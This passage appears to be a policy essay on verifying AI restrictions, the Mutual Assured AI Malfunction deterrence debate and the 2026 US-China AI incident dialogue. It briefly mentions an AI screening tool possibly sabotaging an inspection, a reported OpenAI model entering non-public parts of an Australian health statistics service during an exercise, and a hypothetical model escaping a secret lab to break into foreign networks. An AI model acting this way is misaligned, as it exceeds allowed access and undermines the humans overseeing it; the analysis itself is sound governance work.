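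Making the research illegal would discourage some people from joining a secret project. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative. The estimate is most plausible for companies and university researchers, who fear prosecution and need investors. A state-run programme would not have to worry about prosecution or investors.

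Many of the technical tools are unfinished. For instance, engineers would still have to build and test reliable ways for a chip to report what it is doing. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner.

### What monitoring gives away

Closer monitoring exposes more of what a state wants to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman identified this as the main obstacle to arms control, and the problem may be especially severe for AI. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to design a better bomb, but an inspector who reads training code to check for a banned method may learn the method. Many of the most valuable methods are short enough to remember.

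Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. The same data centre might run a shopping assistant in the morning and software that plans cyberattacks in the afternoon, so inspectors checking one could learn about the other. A full list of data centres would also help a rival that wanted to bomb them.

One proposed remedy is to have an AI system screen a company's code and experiment logs and report to human inspectors only whether it found a violation. This could reduce the exposure considerably, but both governments would have to trust the software. Inspectors would need to know that it had screened all the code, and the company would need to know that it wasn't copying anything. Scher adds that somebody would have to make sure the system couldn't be tricked and wasn't sabotaging the inspection.

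Measuring a data centre's power use reveals much less than reading its code, but it also proves less.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments that can't agree on inspections may resort to threats. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and because every state would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

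The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals couldn't rely on that state's promise never to use them. They would therefore prefer to disable its AI project while they still could, starting with covert interference and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if milder measures failed.

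The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter an attack by being able to retaliate after it. MAIM is instead a standing threat of preventive attack, because the sabotage comes before the danger has materialised. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

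*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage is credible because AI projects are fragile. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could disrupt the supply of chips for months or years. The paper also argues that sabotage would be justified if a large group of AI systems were designing the next generation of AI without human involvement, which it calls an *intelligence recursion*.

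### Four problems with watching a rival

MAIM requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time and to leave harmless ones alone. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could do this reliably, and sets out four problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Rivals can count chips and data centres, but those counts may not measure progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. Senior American officials said it had surprised them, although their intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

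A project might also go from impressive to dominant in a few weeks, and a rival might then learn of the breakthrough too late to interfere. Knowing this, the rival might strike on weak evidence. The state running the project could foresee that and decide to strike first.

There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen frontier model developers in the United States, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because Western companies guard their secrets badly while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which American analysts can examine, but the analysts learn little about unpublished models this way.

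Finally, watching a project can make matters worse. A spy who gets close enough to judge how advanced it is can usually steal from it too, and the victim can't tell which the spy came to do. States might also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced than they are.

These problems can lead to two opposite mistakes. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and sabotage its data centres, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. In a missed breakthrough, American agencies might overlook a new kind of model and fail to act. A government can reduce the risk of one mistake by accepting a higher risk of the other. If it believes that a missed breakthrough would mean permanent subjection, it will tolerate many false alarms.

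### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, whether or not anyone had named the resulting threats. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway. They think MAIM would make this less dangerous because states would discuss what would provoke them, begin with mild interference and gradually add verification.

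They also think there would be more time than Arnold fears, since most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. And they don't believe deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

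The first part of this reply is right that the problems Arnold raises would not disappear if governments rejected MAIM, but accepting it could make them worse. A government that regards sabotage as a normal response will prepare for it, and may then act on evidence that would otherwise have led it to ask questions. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect, because everyone would know if the American power grid went down, whereas rivals might disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had begun.

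The reply also depends on verification that doesn't yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push states towards verification, because wary governments would want a way to avoid needless attacks. But deterrence could instead make verification harder, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, scatter them and mislead anyone trying to count them.

Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, since the risk of failure is enough to deter. They also want early, limited sabotage to warn a state that it has gone too far. But if a training run fails and its engineers blame a software fault, they will fix it and carry on, unaware of any warning. The saboteur would have to drop enough hints for the victim to understand, while leaving enough doubt that the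 victim didn't feel obliged to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a separate objection from analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The analysts argue that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still forces the state to spend heavily on protection and may steer it towards safer methods. Their answer is reasonable, but they are claiming that MAIM would slow a determined state down rather than stop it.

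### A long period of doubt

Arnold warns about sudden breakthroughs, among other things, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity is itself the danger. During such a period, every large chip purchase and every laboratory resignation could look like a sign that the other side was pulling ahead. Rivals who think they are losing their last chance to act will attack on weaker suspicion.

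An analysis from West Point, the US military academy, draws a comparison with the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and on 23 September President Truman announced that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. The debris proved that the test had happened, and American scientists could analyse it without Soviet help.

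A decisive advance in AI wouldn't release anything into the atmosphere, as a nuclear test can, and it might leave no comparable evidence. It could consist of many small improvements, none of them obviously the decisive one, and the developers themselves might disagree about when it had happened. Another government might have to wait until somebody used the model for something no earlier model could do, and even then the first evidence might be a cyberattack that nobody admitted to.

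### The US-China dialogue

Direct talks might clear up some false alarms more easily than espionage could. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both sides announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

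The governments kept the agenda narrow. American officials left chip export controls out of the alert proposal, although those controls are the reason for the smuggling. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended a similarly modest approach, in which the two countries would exchange technical advice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without attempting arms control. The narrow agenda gives the talks a better chance of surviving, but it doesn't cover hidden chips or secret projects.

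On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September President Trump had said he was reluctant to accept new restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Monitoring would be very hard, since an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

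United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but no results were public by early December. The known achievements are therefore one round of talks, an agreement to create a channel and an oral understanding about military decisions.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what should happen after one. The severity threshold would determine, for example, whether American officials had to tell Beijing about an incident OpenAI has disclosed, in which one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

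Even with clear rules, a government could use the channel only for projects it was willing to acknowledge. If a model escaped from a secret laboratory and began breaking into foreign networks, officials would have to choose between warning their rival and keeping the laboratory secret. If they said nothing and the rival traced the intrusion to them, it might reasonably conclude that they had attacked on purpose.
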